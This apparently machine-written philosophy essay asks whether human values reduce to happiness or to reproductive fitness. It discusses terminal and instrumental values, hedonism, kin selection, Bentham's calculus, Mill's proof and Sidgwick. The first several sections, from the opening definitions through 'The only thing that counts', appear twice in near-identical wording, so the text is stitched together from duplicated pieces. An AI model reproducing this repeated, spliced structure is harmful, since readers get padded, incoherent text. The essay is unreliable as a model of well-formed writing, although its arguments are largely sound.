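# Whether human values reduce to happiness or to reproductive fitness

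## What it means to reduce values to happiness or to fitness

People value many things, including health, friendship, knowledge, fairness, their children and good food. A reduction is the claim that people value all of these, or that all of them have value, only because of one underlying thing. Happiness is the oldest candidate, with defenders since ancient Greece. Reproductive fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving copies of its genes to later generations, is a much newer candidate because it depends on the theory of natural selection.

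Those who claim that human values reduce to happiness usually use "happiness" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Tilley (2012), in *Hedonism*, an article for an encyclopedia of applied ethics, warns that equating happiness with pleasure needs an argument, because a pigeon no doubt feels pleasure, but happiness seems to require a more sophisticated mind. Many of the arguments still treat the two as the same.

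Reducing all value to amounts of one thing is appealing partly because people could then compare a holiday with a friendship or a cure for malaria. Tilley reports that most hedonists count this among the greatest advantages of their view. The reduction would also simplify explanation, because every motive or every good would be an instance of the same thing. And anyone who wanted to build a machine that acts well would have to specify only one goal, which is why the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Read the Sequences' *Fake Utility Functions*, complains of constantly meeting people who think they have found the one simple goal that a superintelligent machine would need.

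### Ends and means

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something the person wants only for what it brings. In Read the Sequences' *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes a person who wants chocolate, so wants to drive to the supermarket, and so wants the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the person no longer has a reason to want the keys.

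The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives a more exact version. A desire and a belief can together cause a further desire. For example, I want chocolate and believe the supermarket has some, so I come to want to go there. Any desire that arises or persists in this way is instrumental. The chain can't run in a circle or go back forever, so a person must have some desires without thinking that they will lead to something else she wants. Philosophers call these ultimate desires.

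A thing can have both kinds of value, and one can be positive while the other is negative. The pain of a dog bite is bad in itself but may be useful if it keeps the victim away from more dangerous dogs.

Philosophers more often write "intrinsic" where AI theorists write "terminal", and *Terminal Value*, a short Alignment Forum reference page for AI researchers, treats the words as synonyms. It also cautions that nobody knows how well the idea applies to living organisms, which may not have anything like a tidy list of final goals. Treating the words as synonyms can conflate what someone wants as an end with what is worth wanting as an end. The two can differ, and most of the confusion about reductions starts with conflating them.

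### A father and a sick child

Suppose a father sits up all night with his small daughter, who has a fever. We can ask what motivates him, what makes his act good, and why fathers like him exist. These are questions of motive, worth and origin, and a reduction to happiness or to fitness may be an answer to any of them.

The father wants to fetch water because he believes his child is thirsty, and he wants her thirst gone because he wants her comfortable. Most people would say that his motives can end there. Motivational hedonism is the psychological claim that only pleasure and pain ultimately move us, usually understood as the agent's own pleasure and pain. If it is true, the father has at least one further motive for wanting her comfortable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* includes a parent's care for his child among the standard counterexamples and gives the standard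 replies that the parent takes pleasure in his own good intention, or expects that having it will bring him pleasure later. A hedonist could add that this father cannot bear the crying and wants it to stop.

Tilley points out that a motivational hedonist can agree that people help each other, enjoy doing so, want many things besides pleasure and don't realize that pleasure is what they ultimately want. The father's wish for his daughter's comfort may therefore be real, but the hedonist claims that it depends on a further wish about himself. A single motive without this dependence, in even one person, would refute the view, though it is hard to see how anyone could establish from the outside that such a motive exists.

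Evaluative hedonism is the ethical claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. A hedonist of this kind can praise the father as warmly as anyone else does. On this view, his vigil is good because it spares the child pain and fear, much as a tonsillectomy, in Tilley's example, is good although nobody would want one for its own sake. But the hedonist cannot say that the father's devotion is good apart from any such effect. A value pluralist can, since value pluralism is the view that several things are good in themselves and none reduces to another.

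Hedonistic utilitarianism adds a rule for action to evaluative hedonism, which doesn't by itself settle what the father should do. On this view, the right act is the one that yields the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone. The sum includes his lost sleep and, if he is a surgeon operating in the morning, the risk to his patients.

The question of origin belongs to biology. An organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on the number of copies of its genes that reach later generations, through its own offspring and, in proportion to relatedness, through its relatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* gives the simplified condition that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 for altruism towards kin to evolve:

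rb > c

Here b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is the degree of relatedness between them. If the girl's uncle sat up with her instead, r would be one quarter, and selection would favour his doing so only where the benefit to her was more than four times the cost to him. The father's case is simpler, because his daughter already counts as his own offspring. If fathers in the past who nursed their sick children lost fewer of them than fathers who slept, and if sons inherited the inclination, then it would have spread. (The theory of kin selection is a good deal more complicated than this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* notes that it has come under renewed critical scrutiny.)

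That is an ultimate explanation of the father's behaviour, one that gives the reason selection favoured a trait. A proximate explanation gives the mechanism or motive that produces the behaviour now, here the sound of crying, whatever it sets off in his brain, and his love for her. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) hold that a proper understanding of behaviour needs both, and they worry that some evolutionary writing on humans conflates them.

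The word "ultimate" causes confusion here. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping "ultimate cause" altogether, because biologists use it sometimes for the historical causes of a trait and sometimes for its adaptive function. A reduction to fitness concerns the second sense. The confusion is worse for anyone who reads both biology and philosophy, because an "ultimate desire" in the philosopher's sense is a fact about a person's mind, and so belongs to the *proximate* explanation of what that person does.

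Happiness and fitness can each serve as the answer to each question, which makes six claims in all:

| Question | Reduction to happiness | Reduction to fitness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motive: what moves people? | People ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain (motivational hedonism) | People ultimately want only to pass on their genes |
| Worth: what is good in itself? | Only pleasure (evaluative hedonism) | Only survival and reproduction |
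| Origin: why do people have the values they have? | Every desire grew out of an earlier desire for pleasure | Every value exists because it raised our ancestors' inclusive fitness |

Philosophers call the happiness claim about origin "genetic hedonism", where "genetic" refers to origin, not to genes. Happiness and fitness claims are rivals only when they are about the same thing, such as origin. Someone could consistently hold that pleasure is all people ever want and that natural selection explains why they want it.

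### The only thing that counts

Values do not reduce to happiness or to fitness just because we can easily find some happiness, or some connection with survival and reproduction, in almost anything people do. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, an essay from the same collection, Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that for values to reduce to happiness, "it must be the only consequent". Showing that happiness plays a part in most of our decisions, or even that it is the most important consequence in all of them, would not be enough. He credits the point to a paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, though he could not remember which one. He gives the example of taking an ibuprofen for a headache that comes on while he is writing. He values the relief for its own sake, but that does not show that it was his only reason for taking the pill, or even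 his main one.

Tilley makes a similar point about purposes. Whenever James visits his mother, she lectures him about church and brushing his teeth, but he does not visit her in order to get the lecture. So even if every successful act brought the agent some pleasure, we could not infer that the act was done for pleasure. Tilley also denies that every successful act brings pleasure, since a man who wants to die by electrocution and succeeds has satisfied his desire without enjoying anything.

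A defender of motivational hedonism may answer that a story about pleasure can be made to fit every case, and that we should prefer a theory that covers them all with one motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism gives two replies. The first is that unity is only one of the things we want from a theory of motivation. The second is that the same argument can be made for other motives, since we can also describe everything people do as an attempt to survive, to improve themselves, or to look after those close to them. The second reply seems to me decisive against this argument. These motives cannot each be the only one, so being able to fit a story to every case is poor evidence that the story is true.

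## What it means to reduce values to happiness or to fitness

People value many things, including health, friendship, knowledge, fairness, their children and good food. A reduction is the claim that people value all of these, or that all of them have value, only because of one underlying thing. Happiness is the oldest candidate, with defenders since ancient Greece. Reproductive fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving copies of its genes to later generations, is a much newer one because it depends on the theory of natural selection.

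Defenders of the older claim usually use "happiness" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. In *Hedonism*, an article for an encyclopedia of applied ethics, Tilley (2012) warns that equating happiness with pleasure needs an argument, because a pigeon no doubt feels pleasure, but happiness seems to require a more sophisticated mind. Many of the arguments still treat the two as the same.

A single ground is appealing because it would make all value an amount of one thing, so people could compare a holiday with a friendship or a cure for malaria. Tilley reports that most hedonists count having only one good among the greatest advantages of their view. A single ground could also explain a great deal with very little, because every motive or every good would be an instance of the same thing. And anyone who wanted to build a machine that acts well would have to specify only one goal. The AI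 theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Read the Sequences' *Fake Utility Functions*, complains of meeting people who think they already know the one simple goal that a superintelligent machine would need.

### Ends and means

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something the person wants only for what it brings. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a person who wants chocolate, so wants to drive to the supermarket, and so wants the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the person no longer has a reason to want the keys.

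The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives a more exact version. A desire and a belief can together cause a further desire. For example, someone who wants chocolate and believes that the supermarket has some comes to want to go there. Any desire that arises or persists in this way is instrumental. The chain can't run in a circle or go back forever, so it must start with a desire that a person has without thinking that it will lead to something else she wants. Philosophers call such desires ultimate.

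A thing can have both kinds of value, and one can be positive while the other is negative. The pain of a dog bite is bad in itself but may be useful if it keeps the victim away from more dangerous dogs.

Philosophers more often write "intrinsic" where AI theorists write "terminal". *Terminal Value*, a short Alignment Forum reference page for AI researchers, treats the words as synonyms and cautions that nobody knows how well the idea of terminal value applies to living organisms. Treating the words as synonyms can conflate what somebody wants as an end with what is worth wanting as an end. The two can differ, and much of the confusion about reductions starts with conflating them.

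### A father and a sick child

Suppose a father sits up all night caring for his daughter, who has a fever. One can ask what motivates him, what makes his act good, and why fathers like him exist. Reducing values to happiness or to fitness may be an answer to any of these questions.

The father wants to fetch water because he believes his child is thirsty, and he wants her thirst gone because he wants her comfortable. Most people would say that the explanation can end there. Motivational hedonism is the psychological claim that only pleasure and pain ultimately move us, which usually means our own pleasure and pain. If it is true, the father has at least one further motive, concerning his own pleasure or pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists a parent's care for his child among the standard counterexamples and gives the usual replies: the parent takes pleasure in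 his own good intention, or expects that having it will bring him pleasure later. A hedonist could add that this father cannot bear the crying and wants it to stop.

As Tilley points out, a motivational hedonist can agree that people help each other, enjoy doing so, want many things besides pleasure, and have no idea that pleasure is what they are ultimately after. So the father's wish for his daughter's comfort may be real, but the hedonist claims that it depends on a further wish about himself. A single motive in one person that didn't depend on such a wish would refute the view, though it is hard to see how an observer could be sure of having found one.

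Evaluative hedonism is the ethical claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. An evaluative hedonist can praise the father as warmly as anyone else. His vigil is good because it spares the child pain and fear, much as a tonsillectomy (Tilley's example) is good although nobody would want one for its own sake. But the hedonist cannot say, as a value pluralist can, that the father's devotion is good apart from any pleasure in it or any effect it has on pleasure or pain. Value pluralism is the view that several things are good in themselves and none reduces to another.

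Evaluative hedonism alone does not determine what the father should do. Hedonistic utilitarianism does, because it holds that the right act is the one that yields the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone. That sum includes his lost sleep and, if he is a surgeon operating in the morning, the risk to his patients.

The question of origin belongs to biology. An organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on the number of copies of its genes that reach later generations, through its own offspring and, in proportion to relatedness, through its relatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* gives the simplified condition, from the biologist W. D. Hamilton's work of 1964, under which altruism towards kin evolves:

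rb > c

Here b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is the degree of relatedness between them. If the father's brother sat up with the girl instead, r would be one quarter, and selection would favour his doing so only where the benefit to her was more than four times the cost to him. The father's case is simpler, because his daughter already counts as his own offspring. If fathers in the past who nursed their sick children lost fewer of them than fathers who slept, and if the children inherited the inclination, then it would have spread. (The theory of kin selection is a good deal more complicated than this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* notes that it has come under renewed critical scrutiny.)

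That is an ultimate explanation of the father's behaviour, one that gives the reason selection favoured a trait. A proximate explanation gives the mechanism or motive that produces the behaviour now, here the sound of crying, its effect on his brain, and his love for her. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) hold that understanding behaviour properly requires both, and they worry that some evolutionary writing on humans conflates them.

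The word "ultimate" can cause confusion. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping "ultimate cause" altogether, because biologists use it sometimes for the historical causes of a trait and sometimes for its adaptive function, which is what matters for a reduction to fitness. Readers of both biology and philosophy face a worse confusion, because an "ultimate desire" in the philosopher's sense is a fact about the father's mind and so belongs to the *proximate* explanation of what he does.

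Happiness and fitness can each serve as the answer to each question, which makes six claims in all:

| Question | Reduction to happiness | Reduction to fitness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motive: what moves people? | People ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain (motivational hedonism) | People ultimately want only to pass on their genes |
| Worth: what is good in itself? | Only pleasure (evaluative hedonism) | Only survival and reproduction |
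| Origin: why do people have the values they have? | Every desire grew out of an earlier desire for pleasure | Every value exists because it raised our ancestors' inclusive fitness |

Tilley calls the happiness claim about origin "genetic hedonism", where "genetic" refers to genesis rather than genes. Happiness and fitness claims are rivals only when they are claims of the same kind. Someone could consistently hold that pleasure is all people ever want and that selection explains why they want it.

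### The only thing that counts

Values do not reduce to happiness or fitness just because it is easy to find some happiness, or some connection with survival and reproduction, in almost anything people do. Yudkowsky states the requirement for happiness in another essay, Read the Sequences' *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*: "it must be the only consequent" in all our decisions. Showing that happiness plays a part in most of them, or even that it is the most important consequence in all of them, would not be enough. He credits the point to a paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, though he was not sure which one. His example is taking an ibuprofen for a headache that comes on while he is writing. He values the relief for its own sake, but it does not follow that relief was his only or main reason for taking the pill.

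Tilley makes a similar point about purposes. Whenever James visits his mother, he gets a lecture about church and brushing his teeth, but he does not go home for the lecture. So even if every successful act brought the agent some pleasure, the pleasure need not be the act's purpose. Tilley also denies that every successful act brings pleasure, since a man who wants to die by electrocution and succeeds has satisfied his desire without enjoying anything.

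The fact that we can describe everything people do as a pursuit of pleasure is poor evidence for motivational hedonism. We can also describe it all as an attempt to survive, to improve ourselves, or to look after those close to us, and these cannot each be the only motive. A defender may answer that we should prefer hedonism because it covers all the cases with one motive, but the other accounts do so too, and unity is only one of the things we want from a theory of motivation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism points out.

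Something can even be necessary to every value without being the whole of any of them. Yudkowsky grants that a screensaver making beautiful pictures that nobody ever saw would be worth nothing to him, and that everything he can think of that he values involves people and their experiences. He still denies that his values reduce to experience, because he thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. A hedonist need not share his intuitions, but his position is consistent, so a defender of the reduction has to rule it out.

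The usual way to test whether something has worth apart from pleasure is to imagine the pleasure away and see whether any value is left. Tilley reconstructs an argument of this kind from Ralph Blake, an American philosopher who died in 1950. Blake argues that beauty appears valuable, but that the appearance fades once we set aside every past, present and future pleasure it might bring. In the father's case, the test is to leave out the child's comfort, his own relief and her gratitude years later, and then ask whether there is still anything good in his having stayed. Some people find nothing good left, while others are quite sure that they do. Tilley concludes that such exercises can neither establish nor refute hedonism, because the result depends on who is doing the imagining.

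The requirement also creates a problem within hedonism itself. Hedonists count the absence of pain as a kind of pleasure, but pleasure and pain do not behave like opposite ends of one scale. For example, it makes sense to ask someone where it hurts, but a person who enjoys skydiving cannot say where it feels good. A hedonist could accept this and treat pleasure and the absence of pain as separate goods. Then, as Tilley observes, the theory has two intrinsic goods instead of one, and the easy comparisons that made it attractive are in doubt.

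The claim about fitness must also hold for every human value. Some human desires may be by-products of other traits, never favoured by selection for their own effects. If so, the ultimate explanation of those desires is not that they raised anyone's fitness, and the claim in the bottom right of the table is false as it stands, however well it fits parental love.

### Why one answer does not settle the others

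People often mistake an explanation of where a desire came from for an account of what the person wants. They argue that the father's love exists only because it helped to spread the genes of fathers who felt it, so at bottom the love is selfish. Tilley asks what "selfish" means here. If it means that the father desires his own survival, pleasure or reproduction, the conclusion does not follow, because the object of a desire differs from what keeps the desire in existence. If it means only that acting on the desire tends to spread his genes, the claim may well be true, but it is also true of a father who cares about nothing except his daughter's recovery, so it does not show what he wants.

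Biologists have added to the confusion by using "altruism" in a different sense. In their sense, an organism behaves altruistically when it lowers its own fitness and raises another's, and it needs no mind to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empirical approaches, Sober and Wilson argue that one cannot easily infer either kind of altruism from the other. For example, the father is a psychological altruist if his chain of desires ends with his daughter, but he is not a biological altruist, because keeping her alive typically raises his own fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of a mother bear who risks her life to defend her cubs. Her behaviour can be called altruistic in a broad sense without implying that she acts for the cubs' sake. Biologists can explain it without supposing that she aims at fitness, which would make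 her an adaptation-executer, an organism that acts on traits that served fitness in the past.

None of this shows that the father is a psychological altruist. Selection might have favoured fathers who want their children to be well, or fathers who can't bear to hear a child cry, and both would stay at the child's bedside. Sober and Wilson's *Summary of: 'Unto Others'* (2000) describes earlier psychological and philosophical work on such motives as inconclusive.

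Piccinini and Schulz, whose 2019 proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, think desires should be classified by how they arose as well as by what they are for. If the father came to want his daughter's comfort because he found wanting it rewarding, they would still call him an altruist, but a "non-classical" one. This refines the label, but the object of his desire is still his daughter's comfort.

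Explaining how a value arose does not settle whether it is good either. The same process might have favoured tenderness towards one's own children and hostility towards strangers, and few people would conclude that the two are equally good. The evolutionary debunking argument is a more careful appeal to origins. It holds that a value judgement loses its support once selection explains why we hold it. This requires a further premise about when explaining a belief undermines it. The argument also bears only on how far we should trust the judgement, which may still be true.

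The claims that hedonists have most often combined are those about motive and worth. Jeremy Bentham asserted both in the first two sentences of his best-known book. The two claims have some practical connection. If the father can only act for his own pleasure, there is no point in urging him to stay unless one can show him that he will be happier for it, as Tilley notes of moral persuasion in general. Still, people might be unable to want anything but pleasure even if other things are good too. And someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good can accept that people want many other things for their own sake. Such a hedonist might even hope that the father is thinking only of his daughter, because, as Tilley suggests, the best way to bring pleasure into the world may be to forget about it and pursue peace, knowledge and friendship directly.

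## Pleasure as the only good, from Butler to Sidgwick

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made the classic case against motivational hedonism in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, and added a preface in 1729 to explain it. He was answering the ancient Epicureans, Thomas Hobbes and other writers who explained every passion as a form of self-interest. One of them had traced curiosity to interest or pride.

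Butler distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular passions such as hunger, curiosity, ambition, compassion, and the desires for esteem, knowledge and other people's love. Out of self-love we want external things only as means to happiness, but when we are hungry we want food itself. He argues that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we already have an appetite for food. Since the pleasure depends on the appetite, he concludes that the appetite is for the food and not for the pleasure.

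Butler denies that all passions, even love of one's neighbour, are self-love just because they belong to the person who has them and gratifying them pleases him. He replies that people don't use "self-love" that way. If they did, they would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out what will benefit him from one who ruins himself for revenge or for a friend. He admits that the two kinds of motive often mix, and that we can't always tell which is behind even our own actions. But he thinks people sacrifice their known interests to whims, love and hatred every day, and that they have too little regard for their own good rather than too much.

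According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism, David Hume later extended the list to include bodily appetites such as thirst, the passions for fame, power and vengeance, and the desire for another person's happiness. The entry concludes that Butler and Hume arguably refuted the claim that people desire only their own pleasure.

Hedonists can retreat to a weaker claim by distinguishing basic (ultimate) desires from non-basic (instrumental) ones. On this view, every basic desire is for one's own pleasure, and people want esteem, knowledge or revenge only because they think these things might please them. This is consistent with everything on Butler's and Hume's lists. It is also hard to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even designing a study that could separate basic from non-basic motives would be a serious challenge.

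Butler's argument about the stone has some force even against the weaker claim. If food pleases only someone who already wants it, then a baby's first hunger can't come from expecting the pleasure of eating. But the premise is doubtful as a general rule, because the smell of baking can please a passer-by who had no desire for it. Hunger is also unpleasant, so the hedonist can say that the baby wants to be rid of it. Butler leaves room for this answer when he says that, without the particular passions, self-love would have nothing to pursue except avoiding pain.

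### Bentham's calculus

Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, asserted both motivational and evaluative hedonism in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He writes that pain and pleasure are our "two sovereign masters" and that they determine both what we ought to do and what we shall do. He adds that any effort to escape their rule will only confirm it. This makes his psychology hard to test, because he counts apparent exceptions in its favour in advance.

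Moral persuasion is of little use on people who can act only for their own pleasure. Bentham addresses much of his advice to legislators, who can use pleasure and pain to change how other people behave. But legislators are also governed by their own pleasure and pain, so it is not obvious why they should want to use this power for the general good.

Bentham lists seven things that affect the value of a pleasure or pain. Four belong to the pleasure or pain itself: its intensity, duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Two belong more strictly to the act that produces it. Fecundity is the chance that more of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that the opposite kind will not. The last is extent, the number of people affected. To judge an act, we take one person, add up the pleasures it produces, both at first and later, and subtract the pains. The result is the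 act's good or bad tendency for that person. We then do the same for everyone else affected and add up the results.

Suppose Ann wants to practise the trumpet for two hours this evening, and Ben lives next door. Bentham gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine intensity, duration and certainty is to multiply them. We can ignore how soon each pleasure or pain comes, because they all happen within about a day.

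| Person | Effect | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Enjoys playing | 3 | 2 | 1 | +6 |
| Ann | Has sore lips | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ann | Enjoys playing better tomorrow | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Ben | Has to listen | 2 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Ben | Is tired at work tomorrow | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

Ann's balance is +6 and Ben's is −5, so the total is +1 and Ann should play.

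A clock measures the hours, and people at least know what a probability means, but it is less clear what the intensity numbers mean. Multiplying an intensity by hours makes sense only if an intensity of 2 for one hour is worth exactly as much as an intensity of 1 for two hours. Subtracting Ann's sore lips from her enjoyment requires a unit that pleasure and pain share. Adding Ann's balance to Ben's requires her unit to equal his, and the answer in this example depends on that comparison. If the noise bothers Ben at 3 rather than 2, the total is −1 and Ann should not play.

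Tilley warns against making too much of this problem, because we can often tell that one thing is more pleasant than another without measuring either. Ann does not need units to know that she enjoys playing more than she minds the sore lips. But she has to know whether she gains more than Ben loses, and she can't learn that by ranking her own experiences.

Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out the whole procedure before every moral judgement or every law. He saw it as a standard of exactness that actual reasoning could approach, and he claimed that people already reason this way when they see their interests clearly. His evidence is that an estate in land is worth more if the owner will hold it for longer, is more certain to get it, or will get it sooner. Bentham says that nobody considers the intensity of the pleasures the estate will bring, because that depends on what the owner does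 with it. His example therefore supports his claim for duration, certainty and nearness, which already have units, but not for intensity, which has none.

### Mill's proof

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* first appeared in *Fraser's Magazine* in 1861 and then as a book in 1863. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and he wants to show that it is the only thing desirable as an end. He does not think anyone can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary way. What he offers instead, in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, has three steps:

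1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires his own happiness, so happiness is a good.
2. Each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to all of them together.
3. People desire nothing except happiness, so nothing else is good as an end.

Mill supports the move from "desired" to "desirable" by analogy with "visible", saying that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. But "visible" means "able to be seen", while "desirable", in the sense the proof needs, means "worth desiring". Tilley points out that the argument is invalid if "desirable" changes meaning partway through. He also gives a more charitable version, in which desire is evidence of value rather than proof, and it is reasonable to accept that something is good in itself if and only if we sincerely desire it for its own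 sake.

Desire can be misleading evidence of what is good. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, observes in *The Methods of Ethics* that a man may want champagne that is sure to disagree with him, or revenge when he knows that making peace is in his true interest. Mill could reply that the champagne is pleasant but its ill effects outweigh the pleasure. Still, desire seems to be good enough evidence that happiness is *a* good, and few of Mill's opponents would deny that anyway.

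The step to the general happiness is much weaker. Each runner in a race desires to win, and winning would be a good to each of them, but it does not follow that everyone's winning would be a good to the runners as a group. Mill may mean only that if Ann's happiness and Ben's happiness are each good, then the two together are good. That is plausible, but his premise was that Ann's happiness is a good *to Ann*. He needs a further reason why her happiness should matter to Ben, and Ben's desire for his own happiness is not such a reason.

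### Virtue and money as parts of happiness

Mill needs the claim that people desire only happiness, because otherwise the evidence of desire would support other goods just as well. He admits that people want things that ordinary language distinguishes from happiness, such as virtue, and that they want them as really as they want pleasure. His explanation is that something we first want as a means can become an end through association. Money starts out no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it will buy. But some come to want it for itself, and they want more and more of it even as they lose the desire to spend it.

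When this happens, Mill says, money has become part of the person's happiness. Power, fame and virtue can become parts of it in the same way. Mill thinks we should encourage people to love virtue for its own sake, because nothing else makes them such a blessing to others.

The meaning of "part" is unclear here. If happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, the miser's pleasure in having money can be part of it but the money can't, and by Mill's own account the miser wants the money. But Mill also calls happiness "a concrete whole" whose parts include music, health and virtue. In that sense, people may well want only happiness and the means to it, but a value pluralist could say so too, because "happiness" now means whatever people want for its own sake. The proof seems to need the broad meaning to make its premise true and the narrow one to reach a hedonist conclusion.

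Mill has another argument that might close the gap. He thinks careful self-observation shows that "desiring a thing" and "finding the idea of it pleasant" are two names for the same psychological fact. Even if he is right, Butler's distinction still applies. The father who sits up with his sick daughter may find the idea of her recovery pleasant, but he wants the recovery itself.

Mill anticipates a different objection, that people with settled purposes carry them out without thinking of pleasure, even when doing so brings them more pain than pleasure. He agrees, and explains that desire first produces the will to act, which habit may then sustain without desire. This is a sensible account of how people keep resolutions, but it makes pleasure the origin of the habit and no longer the aim of each act.

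### Higher pleasures

Critics of hedonism have long called it a philosophy fit for swine, since it seems to value the pleasures of poetry no more than an equal amount of any other pleasure. Gregory (2015), in a handbook chapter also called *Hedonism*, writes that a hedonist can follow Bentham, who suggested that preferring poetry to pushpin, a very simple game, is mere prejudice. A hedonist can add that poetry may broaden the mind and so lead to more pleasure later.

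This works less well for whole lives. Gregory cites the philosopher Roger Crisp's example of an oyster whose only experience is a constant mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. Bentham's method lets duration make up for almost any lack of intensity, so if the oyster lives long enough, its life will contain more pleasure than any human life, though few people would envy it.

Mill responded that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. Gibbs (1986) explains in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that Mill lets competent judges decide which of two pleasures is more valuable. If all or almost all people who know both well decidedly prefer one, that one is more valuable.

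Suppose the judges prefer an hour of poetry to an hour of pushpin. If they prefer it because they find it more pleasant, the difference is one of quantity after all. If they find the two equally pleasant and still think poetry better, they seem to value something besides pleasure. Tilley reports the philosopher E. F. Carritt's comparison to a man who says he values nothing but money, but would not get it dishonestly. Such a man clearly values honesty too.

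Gregory thinks hedonists have a coherent reply. The phone may be the only source of noise in his office, but the amount of noise can still depend on other things, such as how many students have the number. Similarly, pleasure could be the only source of well-being even if the worth of each pleasure depended on its object. On this view, however, a man who enjoys owning a Ferrari would need to know how valuable Ferraris are before he could know how well his life was going. Hedonism appealed to many people because it seemed to rule this out. Differences in quality also leave hedonists without Bentham's common unit for comparing pleasures, unless the judges can say how many hours of pushpin an hour of poetry is worth.

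### Sidgwick and the paradox of hedonism

Sidgwick kept evaluative hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, but gave up motivational hedonism, the view that what we desire is always pleasure. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874; seventh edition 1907), he argues that motivational hedonism is contrary to experience, because our desires, from the lowest to the highest, include impulses towards things other than our own feelings, and these impulses sometimes conflict with the desire for pleasure.

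Some hedonists replied that pleasure is always the unconscious aim. Sidgwick grants that this would be difficult to disprove, since getting what we want normally brings some pleasure. But he sees no clear method of finding out what people aim at unconsciously. He also denies that the view gets any real support from claims about what people originally wanted, the kind of claim Mill had used to deal with virtue.

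Sidgwick rejected the view that people desire only happiness, so he could not use Mill's proof, which relied on that view to argue that only happiness is good. But finding a single disinterested motive could no longer refute his form of hedonism.

People who aim only at their own pleasure tend to get less of it, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism. Butler had already noticed that a man can focus so closely on his own interest that he misses many enjoyments within his reach. He compared this to being over-fond of a child, which does the child no good. Sidgwick explains that we can feel many important pleasures only if we want something other than pleasure. The pleasures of benevolence, for example, come only to someone who genuinely wants other people to be happy. Sidgwick believes we usually get the greatest happiness by alternating between concern for ourselves and absorption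 in other things.

The paradox is no objection to evaluative hedonism, but it is awkward for motivational hedonism. If people can enjoy helping others only when they want to help for its own sake, and some people do enjoy it, then those people want something besides pleasure for its own sake. To avoid this conclusion, a motivational hedonist has to say that people would enjoy helping just as much if they wanted to help only as a means to pleasure.

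### Sidgwick's argument that only pleasure is good

Sidgwick reaches his conclusion largely by elimination. Bodily processes such as digestion are useful for staying alive, but considered only as movements of matter they seem to him neither good nor bad. If human life is good in itself, it must therefore be good because of consciousness. He treats beauty in a similar way, claiming that nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could possibly contemplate. The philosopher G. E. Moore later attacked this claim.

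Sidgwick has to consider whether knowing and willing are good too, since consciousness includes them as well as feeling. He argues that a man who prefers a painful truth to a comfortable fiction wants a certain relation between his mind and the facts, not the state of mind the truth puts him in, which is the more painful of the two. If the man later learns that the "truth" was false, he will think he chose wrongly, although his state of mind at the time was just as he remembers it. Similarly, someone who would rather be poor and free than live as a slave in luxury may simply be averse to having another person's will control his own.

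Sidgwick therefore accepts that people want truth and freedom for their own sake, but denies that these are worth wanting apart from their effect on what anyone feels. He finds that he can justify the importance of truth, freedom, beauty or virtue only by the happiness it brings to sentient beings, and he asks readers to "sit down in a cool hour", in Butler's phrase, and see whether they can justify it any other way.

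Sidgwick then appeals to common opinion, since people seem to him to praise these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. They are most impressed by knowledge once it has proved fruitful. When people disputed whether scientists should experiment on live animals, both sides argued mainly about the benefits and the suffering. Sidgwick also expects us to agree that when someone pursues virtue to the point of fanaticism, the general happiness should determine where the limit lies.

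If the proportion is real, it shows that people care about happiness when they judge other goods, but not that they care about nothing else. Sidgwick himself says the argument cannot be completely cogent. His example of knowledge is also less clear than he suggests, because someone who valued knowledge for its own sake would prefer fruitful discoveries too, since they usually lead to further discoveries.

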